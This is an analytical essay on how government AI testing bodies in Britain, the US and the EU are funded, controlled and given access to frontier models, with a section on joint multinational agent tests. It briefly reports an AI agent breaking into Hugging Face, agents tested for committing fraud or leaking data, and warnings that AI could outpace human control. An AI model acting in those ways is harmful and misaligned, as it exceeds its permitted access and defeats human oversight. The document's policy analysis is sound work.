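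MPs had trouble arranging a meeting with the institute, although ministerial control should at least make it answerable to Parliament. The Commons business committee asked for a meeting in July 2026. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, complained to de Zoete in a letter of 7 September, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, that nobody had confirmed the request for almost two months and that the date then on offer fell when MPs would be away. *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026) records that the institute gave evidence on 13 October, after representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. The committee formally examines the business department, but the institute belongs to the Cabinet Office, so the MPs who follow its work most closely do not oversee its parent department.

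### The institute's money

The usual figure for the institute's budget is about £66 million a year. A second figure, £240 million, comes from the 2025 Spending Review, in which the Treasury set departments' day-to-day budgets for three years, to March 2029, and their investment budgets for four, to March 2030. That is an average of £80 million a year over three years or £60 million a year over four.

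In October 2026 the Treasury announced another £120 million for testing, research and technical standards. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) does not give a period for this money, although it includes £10 million "per year" for research on jobs and £23 million over three years for a separate institute for AI economics. Spread over three years, the £120 million would add £40 million a year to the AI Security Institute's usual £66 million, an increase of about 60 per cent. If the institute had to spend it all in one year, its budget would nearly triple and then fall back.

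Official totals do little to clarify the position. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published around the start of December, put the Budget's contribution at £500 million for testing frontier AI, cyber defence, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. It added that the last Spending Review had provided £200 million. That is less than the £240 million usually cited for the institute alone, so the two figures must cover different things. An outsider would therefore struggle to find a reliable baseline for detecting a quiet cut.

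A multi-year settlement still gives the director more security than the American center's annual grant. But the Treasury makes that settlement with a department, and Parliament votes money to whole departments, so MPs never vote separately on the institute's share. No statute stops the parent department from moving the money elsewhere. The department that negotiated the 2025 settlement ceased to exist less than four months into the period the settlement covered. Even so, nobody appears to have cut the institute's funding because of its findings, and the change announced in 2026 was an increase.

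Reports have put the institute's budget at six or eight times the American center's. Both figures can be right, depending on which sums are compared. The table converts pounds at about $1.34, the rate Raconteur used in an article on the July reorganisation.

| British budget for one year | American budget for one year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| £66 million ($88 million) | $15 million, including part of the modernisation loan | 5.9 |
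| £60 million ($80 million), a quarter of the 2025 settlement | $10 million, the grant alone | 8.0 |
| £66 million ($88 million) | $10 million, the grant alone | 8.8 |
| £106 million ($142 million), if the new £120 million lasts three years | $10 million, the grant alone | 14.2 |

The lower ratio better reflects what each body could spend in 2026. The higher one compares regular funding, which matters more for long-term hiring. If Congress had adopted Obernolte's proposal for $100 million a year and then appropriated the money, the American center's funding would have exceeded the £66 million figure.

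The British money has paid for about 200 staff, more than 100 of them technical, according to the job advertisement. The institute has also made Inspect, its software for testing models, available to anyone. It has awarded more than £27 million to over 60 research teams working on how to make AI systems behave as intended.

The government's other dealings with AI companies could affect the institute's independence. The October package included £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which OpenAI and Anthropic will support with up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The lab is separate from the institute, but the institute tests both companies' models, and ministers might prefer not to embarrass the companies while that support continues.

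### Who sets the remit

Peter Kyle, then the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, changed the institute's name from "Safety" to "Security" in February 2025. He announced the change at a security conference in Munich. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and that other programmes in his department dealt with bias. He had "instructed" the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any source, open or closed, and had created a team inside it to study criminal uses of AI with the Home Office, the interior ministry.

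The letter shows that Kyle, as minister, decided which risks the institute would study, which kinds of model it would test and how part of it was organised. He did not need anyone's consent. He was directing the institute's operations at a general level, and he did not need to threaten its budget to do so.

It is less clear how much the testers' work changed. In DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Kyle said the institute's work would stay the same, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. Yet the AI Security Institute later described a shift to a "more focused remit". These accounts are compatible if Kyle mostly confirmed existing priorities and ruled out a few peripheral subjects. The institute also kept risks from AI models themselves within its work, an important subject that the word "security" might have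 excluded. Kyle's letter mentioned these risks as well as those from people misusing the models.

The same press release announced a partnership between the government and Anthropic to use AI in public services. It also presented the revitalised institute as a way to raise public confidence and encourage people to adopt AI. Those aims are reasonable for a science department but awkward for a testing body, because an honest finding may reduce confidence.

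Burnham later used the same power to give the institute more work. In late November 2026 he offered its expertise to other countries and to AI companies, and his office said it would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The institute has 200 staff, so its director may have to take people off planned tests to do this work.

### The warning letter of November 2026

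On 29 November 2026, the institute sent Prime Minister Andy Burnham a letter about the growing risks of AI. He read parts of it to a committee of senior MPs the next day and asked the institute to publish it, which it did that afternoon. De Zoete and Burnikell signed the letter as the institute's directors (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026).

The letter was mainly about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors without human involvement. The directors wrote that this prospect had come much closer in recent months, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. They also saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. They concluded, as quoted in LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause 'significant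 harm' without new rules*, that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's capacity to oversee and control them, but they called this belief "highly uncertain".

In this case, closeness to ministers clearly helped. The prime minister read the warning within about a day and repeated it in Parliament, and his office published the letter on the government's website.

But the letter is weak evidence that the institute could publish something the government disliked. Burnham wanted an international agreement on AI during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027, and an expert warning supported his case. The letter also gave general advice, whereas a report that named one company's product or criticised a government decision would put more strain on the institute's relationship with the government. The letter is still some evidence, because Burnham published it even though its doubts about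 current safety techniques strengthen the argument for a domestic law that ministers have resisted.

### The access dispute

In the spring of 2026 the institute seemed to have privileged access. Anthropic gave it the Mythos model in April, and The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that no other government organisation outside the United States received the model for safety testing. The institute released its findings six days after Anthropic announced Mythos, and security experts widely cited them.

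On 12 June Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier* by RUSI, a British defence think tank. Read literally, the order covered British civil servants. Four days later a minister assured the House of Lords that the institute had used both Mythos and Fable to identify risks before their release, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The assurance concerned past access and left open whether the institute would get access to the next model.

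Anthropic launched its next Mythos model, Mythos 5.1, for approved American organisations on 1 September without first giving the institute access. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* notes that Anthropic had never before excluded the institute from its pre-release tests. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) cites people who told the Financial Times that the decision caused concern in the institute and elsewhere in government. Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, raised the decision with Burnham in the Commons. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reports that Burnham replied that AI posed risks to national security but could also help to keep people safer.

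On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Burnham met President Trump in New York the same day, during a trip on which he promoted the institute as a leader in AI safety. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the institute until American officials had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, whose head had reportedly told the American center in June to stop publishing. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose article appeared in Business Standard.

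An American official gave two reasons: the government wanted to secure its own systems before partners received the models, and the developers were American companies. The first reason is legitimate, since a model that finds unknown flaws in software could expose American networks if it leaked, but it supports a short delay better than an indefinite one. The official also said that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. That is hard to reconcile with the institute's early access to Mythos in April, unless American officials had already finished their own review.

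De Zoete addressed the missing model in a letter to Byrne, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. He wrote that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, and that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1. He added that his staff spoke to Anthropic and other companies every day. The tone is mild for a public official explaining to Parliament why he couldn't do part of his job. He may simply have been diplomatic, or he may have believed that Anthropic had no choice. But a director who needed Anthropic's goodwill for its next model would also be expected to write this way.

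Washington later dropped the policy for Britain. NDTV Profit reported that the institute would again evaluate models before release, after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI. The institute had lost access to models under a general policy towards foreign governments, which applied regardless of its conduct. Nothing in the episode suggests that British or American officials were punishing it for a finding.

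It is unclear who made the first decision, on Mythos 5.1. Press reports said that Anthropic had declined to supply the model, but Anthropic announced that it was working with the US government to extend access to foreign partners, which suggests that the government already had some influence over access. Who decided affects what a remedy could achieve, because Britain can regulate a company that sells products in Britain but can't regulate the US government.

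### What the money could buy

Bloomberg called the institute the world's best-funded government AI body in its report on the request to withhold models from it. Another £120 million in August could have paid for more testers and computing power, but it would not have changed the request, and the testers would have had no early version of Opus 5.5 to work on.

Money was more useful after a model's public release. A well-funded institute could buy access to a model such as Opus 5.5 through an ordinary account and start testing it on launch day. It would still lack the version without safeguards, and customers would already be using the model before the institute found any flaw. Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to organisations it had approved, so money alone could not secure access. The institute needs no permission to test models that anyone can download, and its work on them is limited by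 staff, computing power and time.

A good budget may also have helped indirectly. Companies have a practical reason to work with testers who find serious vulnerabilities, as the British institute has. Its reputation gave Narayan something to offer when he asked Washington to change course. This plausibly explains the reversal, but American officials may have acted for other reasons, such as Britain's importance as an intelligence partner.

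### Guardrails for Growth

British governments have been inconsistent about giving the institute a basis in law. When it was still called the AI Safety Institute, the government promised to put it "on a statutory footing", according to *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* from SCL, a society for technology lawyers. Even that plan aimed to strengthen voluntary cooperation with developers. In July 2025 an MP asked whether the institute would receive statutory powers. The minister replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use, and made no commitment on the institute (Clark, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* noted that the institute still had no statutory power and called for a single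 AI regulator.

On 18 November, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee made a more detailed proposal in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The report praises the institute's work but concludes that goodwill is not enough, because a company can still keep a new model from the testers until launch, stay silent about an incident or disregard the institute's view of whether a model is safe. The last point matters even when access is good, because a company can currently give the institute its model, receive a worrying result and release the model unchanged.

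The committee identified ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of legal powers to obtain models. It asked for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. Under the plan, as SCL summarises it, ministers would decide which risks society should accept, because they answer to Parliament. The institute would supply technical evidence for those decisions. A new and separate regulator would enforce the requirements, with powers to:

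- require independent checks of a company's safety claims
- pause high-risk training and testing
- delay or ban a model's release
- suspend a service whose risks nobody could control

Developers of high-risk systems would have to give independent evaluators "meaningful access", and a major change to a system would trigger a new assessment.

If the institute is separate from the regulator, engineers may speak more openly to its scientists, who can't fine their employer or block a launch. But the separation would be incomplete if the institute's evidence could lead the regulator to ban a product, because a company's lawyers would then treat every conversation with the testers as part of an enforcement case. The American H.R. 9363 deals with this problem by stopping governments from using information that companies supply voluntarily to regulate them. The committee wants test results to have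 consequences, so copying that rule would defeat much of its purpose.

The plan would also leave the institute's relationship with ministers largely unchanged. None of the ten gaps concerns the director's security of tenure, a protected budget or the right to publish without approval. The committee does say that Britain must protect and strengthen the institute's access to talent. But even if the institute gained a legal right to see every model, a minister could still rewrite its remit by letter, as Kyle did.

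### Would a law cost Britain its access?

Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds set out the government's case against legislation in a BBC interview in early December. Blaise Metreweli, the head of the foreign intelligence service MI6, had just suggested that developers must allow independent testing. Reynolds replied that Britain might lose access to the most advanced models if it made this a legal requirement, according to Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*. US companies develop these models, with Chinese companies some way behind, and he argued that no single country could control them by passing a law. He said that having rules but "no one to regulate" would be as bad as hosting every developer and having no rules.

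The committee accepts part of this. It notes in its report that the companies behind most of the leading models have their headquarters in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction. A British regulator's main source of leverage over them would be access to the British market. That could work for a product such as Opus 5.5, which Anthropic wants to sell in Britain. It would have been little use for Mythos 5.1, the model most clearly withheld from the institute in 2026, because that model was available only to American organisations.

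Reynolds's argument can be made stronger. Companies now offer the institute things that would be hard to define in a statute, such as versions of their models without safeguards, details of internal defences and help from their engineers. A company under a legal duty might provide only the minimum, in which case the institute would have a firm right to test models but its tests would be less thorough.

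Britain lost access in September even though it had passed no law and had kept on good terms with the companies, which is a serious problem for Reynolds's position. He also offered no example of a company leaving a country because it had to submit a model for testing. A company can refuse a voluntary request with almost no consequences, but leaving to avoid a legal duty would mean giving up its British customers. A legal duty could also help a company that wanted to cooperate, because its executives could tell the White House that British law required them to.

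That defence would help somewhat against an informal request like September's, but much less against a binding order like the one in June. A company facing contradictory legal orders from London and Washington would probably obey Washington, because its headquarters, its staff and most of its computing power are in the United States. The case for a British law is strongest when a company is reluctant to make the transfer and the American government doesn't much mind, and weakest when the American government forbids it.

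A workable compromise might be a legal minimum, such as a fixed number of weeks' access before a model goes on sale in Britain, with deeper cooperation left to voluntary agreement. Ministers would still have to negotiate with Washington over models that American law prevents from leaving the country. Reynolds's prediction about how companies would react remains untested in Britain, but the European Union already has legal powers to demand access to models.

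## The EU AI Office

The EU AI Office has a legal right to access the models it tests, whereas British testers rely on the goodwill of companies. It is a regulator as well as a testing body, and it is part of the European Commission, the executive that proposes EU laws and enforces many of them. The Commission can fine a company that refuses to let the Office test a model. The Office therefore depends much less on companies than the American and British bodies do, but it depends at least as much on its political leadership.

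### Powers over general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks, such as cyberattacks or loss of control over the model. These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026, according to its *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended much of the Act and postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems, but left the Commission's powers over general-purpose models unchanged.

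The Commission would normally begin by requesting documents. The current text of *Article 91* of the AI Act lets it demand any information it needs to check whether a provider is complying. *Article 92* lets the Office test the model, after consulting a board of national representatives, if the documents are not enough to judge compliance. The Office may also test a model to investigate a large-scale risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel.

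The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted thirteen days before enforcement began, sets out the depth of access. The Commission can ask for a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), the computers that run it, and every level of access the company gives its own employees. It can set a minimum connection speed so that a slow connection doesn't ruin the test. It can also make the company switch off any logging of what the testers do, because a developer who saw the test questions could train its next model to pass them.

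The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the testing, choosing them from the scientific panel, through an open call or through public procurement. The experts must be independent of AI providers. To check this, the Commission looks at shared ownership, staff and resources, and at contracts over at least the previous twelve months. A company can object to an expert but has no veto. The rules do not make the experts independent of the Commission, which selects them and can end an appointment if an expert's independence or security comes into doubt.

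Under *Article 101* of the AI Act, the European Commission can fine a company that refuses access, ignores a demand for information or breaks its duties under the Act. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. The Commission can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal. In urgent cases it can keep a model off the market before formally opening proceedings, if it finds on first examination that the provider has broken the Act.

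It is less clear whether the Office can test a model before release, as the British institute often does. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, so a developer could argue that the testers must wait until launch. But providers must tell the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, and the power to keep a model off the market would be of little use if nobody could examine it first.

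The Act also has the same limit as the law that British MPs want. It has real force over a model on general sale in Europe, but little over one that the US government forbids a company to share.

### The first four months of enforcement

The Office sent its first formal requests for information within weeks of gaining its powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, but Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set of requests covered the safety and security of models, including independent external testing. The Commission has not named the companies that received it, but Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies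 that had not published the required summaries of their training data.

The requests followed a serious incident in July, when an agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models. Asked about OpenAI's agents on 11 September, the Commission's spokesman said it was "high time" for providers to get their advanced models under control (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). He added that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission was also building secure facilities to test models itself, but would not say which versions of the companies' models were available in Europe.

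By early December the Commission did not appear to have announced any test under Article 92 or any fine under Article 101, so nobody has seen how the Office handles an unwelcome finding. Four months is a short time for a new regulator, and a sensible one would ask for documents before running tests or imposing fines.

The decision to use these powers is political as well as technical. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that a few days before enforcement began, researchers and campaigners urged Virkkunen and the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, in a letter to use the powers "with confidence and resolve". The article also reports that President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price", after the Commission announced a fine of €890 million for Google under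 a different law. The fine is evidence that the Commission will act against a large American company despite the political risk. But the same leaders negotiate with Washington on trade, and they could delay a test of an American model without refusing the Office's request to run one.

### An office without a separate legal existence

The European Commission created the Office by its own decision in January 2024, before the AI Act became law. *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) places the Office within the Commission's directorate-general for communications networks, content and technology and requires it to follow that department's annual management plan. The Commission can revise the decision without asking Parliament or the member states.

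The AI Act did not change this arrangement. SpringLex's *Article 88 Enforcement of the obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) reproduces the article that gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce these rules. The Commission must entrust the work to the Office, but "without prejudice to the powers of organisation of the Commission", so the Commission can still decide how the Office is run. Under the Act's definitions, quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a*, any reference to the AI Office means the Commission, so the Office legally has no decisions of its own for the Commission's leaders to overrule.

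The Office also has to promote the technology it regulates. Under the 2024 decision, it must support the "accelerated development, roll-out and use" of trustworthy AI and contribute to European competitiveness. Britain's institute has worked under officials with two similar aims, but in the EU the testing body itself has both.

Article 92 does not require test results to be published. The Omnibus requires the Office to publish certain enforcement decisions, including the names of the companies and any penalties, but only for the AI systems it supervises, which are products such as chatbots, and not for the models underneath them. A worrying test result might become public through a fine or a recall, but if the Commission settled the matter privately with the company, outsiders might never learn that the test had taken place.

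### Staff, budget lines and outside contracts

The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Britain's institute has more than five times as many staff and no enforcement duties. The official documents do not guarantee a specific number of staff. Under the 2024 decision, the Office's officials must come from the department's existing staff, and other funding must come from the Digital Europe Programme, an EU programme that funds digital technology.

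| Resource | Where it comes from | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent officials | Staff already in the department or moved within it | The Commission, when it allocates posts each year |
| Temporary and contract staff | Administrative spending in the Digital Europe Programme | The Commission, within totals that Parliament and the Council vote |
| Tests, tools and studies | The programme's money for AI, called Specific Objective 2 | Parliament and the Council in the annual budget; the Commission when it plans the spending |
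| Outside experts | The scientific panel, open calls and procurement | The Commission |
| Access to models | The AI Act and the July 2026 rules | The Commission, by deciding when to demand it; Parliament and the Council, by amending the Act |

Outside contractors can make up for some of the missing staff. In July 2025 the Commission invited bids for technical assistance worth about €9 million, with separate lots for subjects such as chemical and biological risks, hacking and loss of control. Contractors can bring skills that a civil service struggles to recruit. But they have a commercial reason to please the Commission, which decides whether to hire them again.

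The Omnibus added a sentence to the Act saying that the Office "shall be allocated adequate resources". Parliament passed the package by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and its summary, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), presents the Office's role as strengthened. But the new sentence begins "Without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so it doesn't oblige anyone to approve a particular sum. The preamble calls more specifically for enough permanent staff with technical expertise, but a preamble creates no right to them. The new sentence may mainly help members of Parliament, who can now cite a legal standard when they ask why the testing unit is so small.

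The Digital Europe Programme, the Office's main source of operating money, ends in 2027 with the EU's current seven-year budget. The Office will therefore spend much of its first year of enforcement waiting for the Commission, Parliament and national governments to agree on a replacement.

### Austria's data protection authority: case C-614/10

EU law requires far more independence of data protection authorities than of the AI Office. The 1995 Data Protection Directive required them to act "with complete independence", and in 2012 the Court of Justice ruled on what that meant for an authority housed inside a government department, in a case brought by the Commission. The Commission has since put its own AI regulator inside one of its departments.

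In *Case C-614/10* (2012), the Court of Justice of the European Union found three ties between Austria's Datenschutzkommission (DSK) and the Federal Chancellery, the office of the head of government, that were incompatible with complete independence. The DSK was formally free of instructions when it carried out its duties, but the Court rejected Austria's argument that this was enough.

The first tie was the managing member, a career Chancellery official who ran the DSK's daily business. A superior at the Chancellery supervised this official and could influence their promotion. The Court thought this could lead to "prior compliance", in which a person adjusts their decisions to suit a superior without being asked. The DSK's staff were also Chancellery officials under Chancellery supervision, and its office was integrated with the Chancellery's departments. The Chancellor also had a right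 to be informed about everything the DSK did. According to Inside Privacy, the Commission argued that such links exposed the DSK to indirect influence and damaged its appearance of impartiality.

The Court found that the ties themselves were enough for a breach because they kept the DSK from being "above all suspicion of partiality", according to MediaLaws' *Commission v. Austria*. It did not find that the Chancellor had interfered in a case, and MediaLaws reports that it made no comment on how the DSK had done its work. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, compares the case with an earlier one against Germany (EDPS (2012)). In that case, the Court held that the mere risk of political influence over an authority's decisions was enough to breach the directive.

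The Court said that data protection authorities "need not be given a separate budget" to be independent, as quoted by Out-Law News. The European Data Protection Supervisor has its own heading in the EU budget, but the Court did not require member states to copy this. A country could place its authority under a ministry for budgetary purposes, but it could not supply staff and equipment in a way that stopped the authority from acting with complete independence. Lending the authority officials who remained under the Chancellery's supervision had that effect.

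Legislators later went further than the Court's Austrian judgment, which did not require a separate budget. The General Data Protection Regulation, which replaced the directive in 2018, requires each data protection authority to have a separate, public annual budget, although this may form part of the national budget. Each authority must also choose its own staff, who answer only to its members.

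The AI Office would fail the Austrian test on every point. Unlike the DSK, it lacks even formal freedom from instructions. Its staff are officials of the department that houses it, and their superiors decide their careers. The Commission's leadership can find out everything the Office does because in law the Office is the Commission.

But the ruling does not bind the Office. The EU's treaties and its Charter of Fundamental Rights require independent control of data protection but contain no equivalent for AI testing. Austria's case also gave a special reason for strictness, because the DSK supervised the Chancellery itself. The AI Office mostly supervises private companies, while the European Data Protection Supervisor oversees the EU institutions' own compliance with the AI Act, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) notes. The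 treaties also forbid commissioners to take instructions from any national government, which is more protection from politics than a minister's department has.

That defence is weaker than it looks, because the Court was concerned with officials who anticipate what their superiors want, and this can happen whether the superior is a chancellor or a commissioner. The AI Act requires the national authorities that enforce its other rules to act "independently, impartially and without bias", and the authority that handles the most dangerous models seems to need at least as much independence.

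### The fee on large online platforms

The EU funds supervision differently under Article 43 of the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms. The Commission charges an annual fee to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The fees must cover the Commission's estimated costs of supervising them, and each provider's share depends largely on its number of users. No provider pays more than 0.05 per cent of its worldwide net income for the previous year, so one with a profit of €10 billion would pay at most €5 million, and one that made a loss would pay nothing.

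Meta and TikTok challenged their 2023 fees and won in the General Court, the EU's lower court, on 10 September 2025. The Commission had set out its method for counting users only in its individual decisions to the companies. The court held that the method was an essential part of the fee, so the Commission should have adopted it through a delegated act, a general rule that Parliament or the Council can block. The court annulled the decisions but kept their effects in place for up to twelve months while the Commission corrected the procedure. It did not strike down the fee or the cap.

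A fee like this would make the Office's income less dependent on the annual competition for EU money. It would not reduce the Commission leadership's control, because the Commission estimates the costs, employs the staff and decides which investigations to open. Companies could also challenge the fee formula in court. A cap based on profit would work poorly for AI, because a developer that spends all its revenue on computing power could owe nothing while releasing the models that most need testing.

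Neither the AI Act nor the Omnibus includes an annual fee on developers of general-purpose models. The Omnibus introduces two narrower charges for AI systems under the Office's supervision. The provider of a high-risk system that needs outside certification must pay the certifying body directly for the tests (European Commission's *Article 75*). The Office can also reclaim its costs from a company that has broken the rules. Fines in these cases go into the general EU budget, so the Office can't increase its funds by imposing more of them. None of these provisions funds tests of models under Article 92.

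### Should the Office become an agency?

Parliament originally wanted something closer to an agency, which would have its own legal existence, according to *European Commission prepares to launch Office for AI* (2024), an anonymous blog post relaying reporting by the news site Euractiv. Negotiators reportedly reduced this to an office inside the Commission with a separate budget line. The Commission then decided to fund the Office from an existing programme.

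An agency could have a director with a fixed term and staff whose careers did not depend on the department that promotes European AI. It could publish a finding about an American model while the Commission was negotiating with Washington, and the Commission could truthfully say that it had no control over the timing. A separate budget would also let outsiders see what the EU spends on testing, which is hard to see while the money is part of a larger programme.

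One legal objection to a new agency is that, since the *Meroni* judgment of 1958, the Court of Justice has limited how much discretion EU institutions may hand to outside bodies. This limits what an agency could decide but doesn't rule one out. The EU's securities regulator, an agency, already supervises credit rating agencies and can fine them. A more practical objection is that a new agency would need legislation, a location and staff, and AI models would advance by several generations in the meantime. Parliament and the Council would still vote each year on any EU contribution to its budget. National governments also usually sit on agencies' management boards, and some have domestic AI companies to protect.

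The Commission also has authority that a small agency would lack. It fined Google €890 million, which gives other companies good reason to hand over their models. This is an argument for leaving fines and recalls with the Commission. It is a much weaker argument for keeping the testers there, since a company would fear a fine no matter who employed them.

The Commission could separate the two functions without waiting for an agency. By revising its 2024 decision, it could give the head of the testing unit a fixed term, publish the unit's budget and promise to release a summary of every completed test unless security or trade secrets prevented it. Officials would then have to justify withholding a result. But a later Commission could withdraw these protections just as easily, unless Parliament and the Council wrote them into the AI Act.

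## Joint tests by national AI institutes

In July 2025, a year before it could enforce the AI Act against developers, the EU AI Office took part in a joint test of AI agents with eight national institutes. The Office ran hacking tests that others had designed. Staff at Kenya's institute wrote new tasks about fraud, but there is no record of them running a model.

Adan and colleagues studied whether taking part in a test gives an institute any control over it. They used a new framework for analysing control to examine who did what in three such joint exercises and in twelve African evaluation projects.

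### How the study classifies control

The framework is called PAAI, for power, access, adequacy and independence. *Power* combines design authority with infrastructure authority, which is control over the resources used for a test. *Access* covers the terms of use, such as how long access lasts and whether evaluators run models themselves or work from someone else's output. *Adequacy* is whether a test is rigorous and suits the place whose risks it is meant to describe. *Independence* is whether evaluators can choose what to test, publish results, repeat the work and continue it without relying on a supplier's goodwill.

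An institute has "framework authority" over the design of a joint test if it decides what counts as harm and how to score it. It has a lower level of authority, "content authority", if it contributes tasks, data or languages under rules that others have set.

Three researchers coded every case separately from public documents, then discussed their disagreements until they agreed. They used four levels of independence:

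- none, if the team had no documented control over targets, execution or publication
- minimal, if it contributed content but could not run or continue the test
- partial, if it controlled design and publication but relied on resources that someone could withdraw
- high, if it controlled design, execution and publication and lacked only money or staff

Being named as an author did not raise a team's level.

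The paper also sorts cases into four configurations. In "extractive collaboration", outsiders control the infrastructure and most or all of the design, as in Kenya's work in the joint exercises. In "dependent innovation", a team designs a test but needs other people's resources to run it. An example is AfroBench, which covers 64 African languages. Masakhane, a community of African language researchers, designed it and ran it on credits from Google and OpenAI. In "constrained independence", a team controls the design and at least part of the infrastructure but can't afford to do more. The paper's example is Lelapa AI, a South African company that built and tested a small language model using free Microsoft credits. This example fits the category awkwardly, because Microsoft could have withdrawn the credits. "Execution without design" describes the EU AI Office in July 2025.

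### The three exercises

The institutes' international network held a pilot in November 2024, in which the United States, Britain and Singapore tested Meta's Llama 3.1 model.

The next exercise, in February 2025, tested whether safeguards hold in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts. Singapore then ran them on two models that anyone can download, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. Britain led separate hacking tests.

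The network tested AI agents in July 2025 and published the results at a meeting in Vancouver, according to the European Commission. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *International Joint Testing Exercise* that two agents were given 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks tested whether the agents would commit fraud when asked or leak private information. On average, one agent behaved safely in about 46 per cent of tasks and the other in about 23 per cent. Britain again led the hacking tests.

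Neither report shows which company's model did badly. Vij and colleagues name the two models but keep their scores anonymous, while Seah and colleagues call the agents Model A and Model B. The institutes wanted to improve testing methods, so anonymity was a reasonable choice. But it makes the exercises poor evidence of whether institutes working together would publish an unwelcome finding about a named product.

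Adan and colleagues made one record for each institute in each exercise. They counted all ten members in the first two exercises and nine in the third, which the United States missed, for a total of 29 records. The pilot's report names only the three leaders, so the other seven records for the pilot are blank, leaving 22 that describe a role.

### Kenya's institute

In February 2025, Kenyan staff judged whether the models' Kiswahili answers were acceptable and wrote the analysis for that language. The models sometimes gave a warning and then supplied part of the harmful instructions anyway. Singapore had written the guide that the annotators followed and the software that calculated the scores.

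Kenya did more in July, when its staff wrote ten tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, about one in eight of the fraud tasks, and built the simulated tools that agents needed to attempt them. They also translated and annotated the Kiswahili tests and helped analyse the hacking results. Of the institutes without a leading role, only Kenya and France contributed new tasks. Singapore ran Kenya's tasks on its own platform and scored them by its own method.

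The French and South Korean institutes ran experiments of their own. French staff thought the instructions for the AI models used as judges included an unnecessary question, so they wrote different instructions and tried them on a model they hosted themselves. South Korean staff varied a setting that controls the randomness of a model's answers and found no significant difference in safety. Kenya apparently could not run such experiments, so a Kenyan researcher who doubted the scoring would have had to ask Singapore to rerun the test. Such doubt would have been reasonable, because the AI judges disagreed with human annotators most often on Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

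Those disagreements did not distort the main results, however, because Seah and colleagues used the human annotators' labels to calculate how often agents behaved safely. Kenyan staff therefore had considerable influence over the Kiswahili figures. The institutes also refined their definitions of safety together. Adan and colleagues rate Kenya's independence in July as minimal. That fairly describes its inability to run another test, but it may understate Kenya's influence on the findings of this one.

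Kenya might not need anyone's permission to repeat the February exercise. Singapore published the datasets, the testing software is open source, and the models are available to download, so a Kenyan team would mainly need computing power. The July exercise is harder to repeat because one developer had not released its agent for download.

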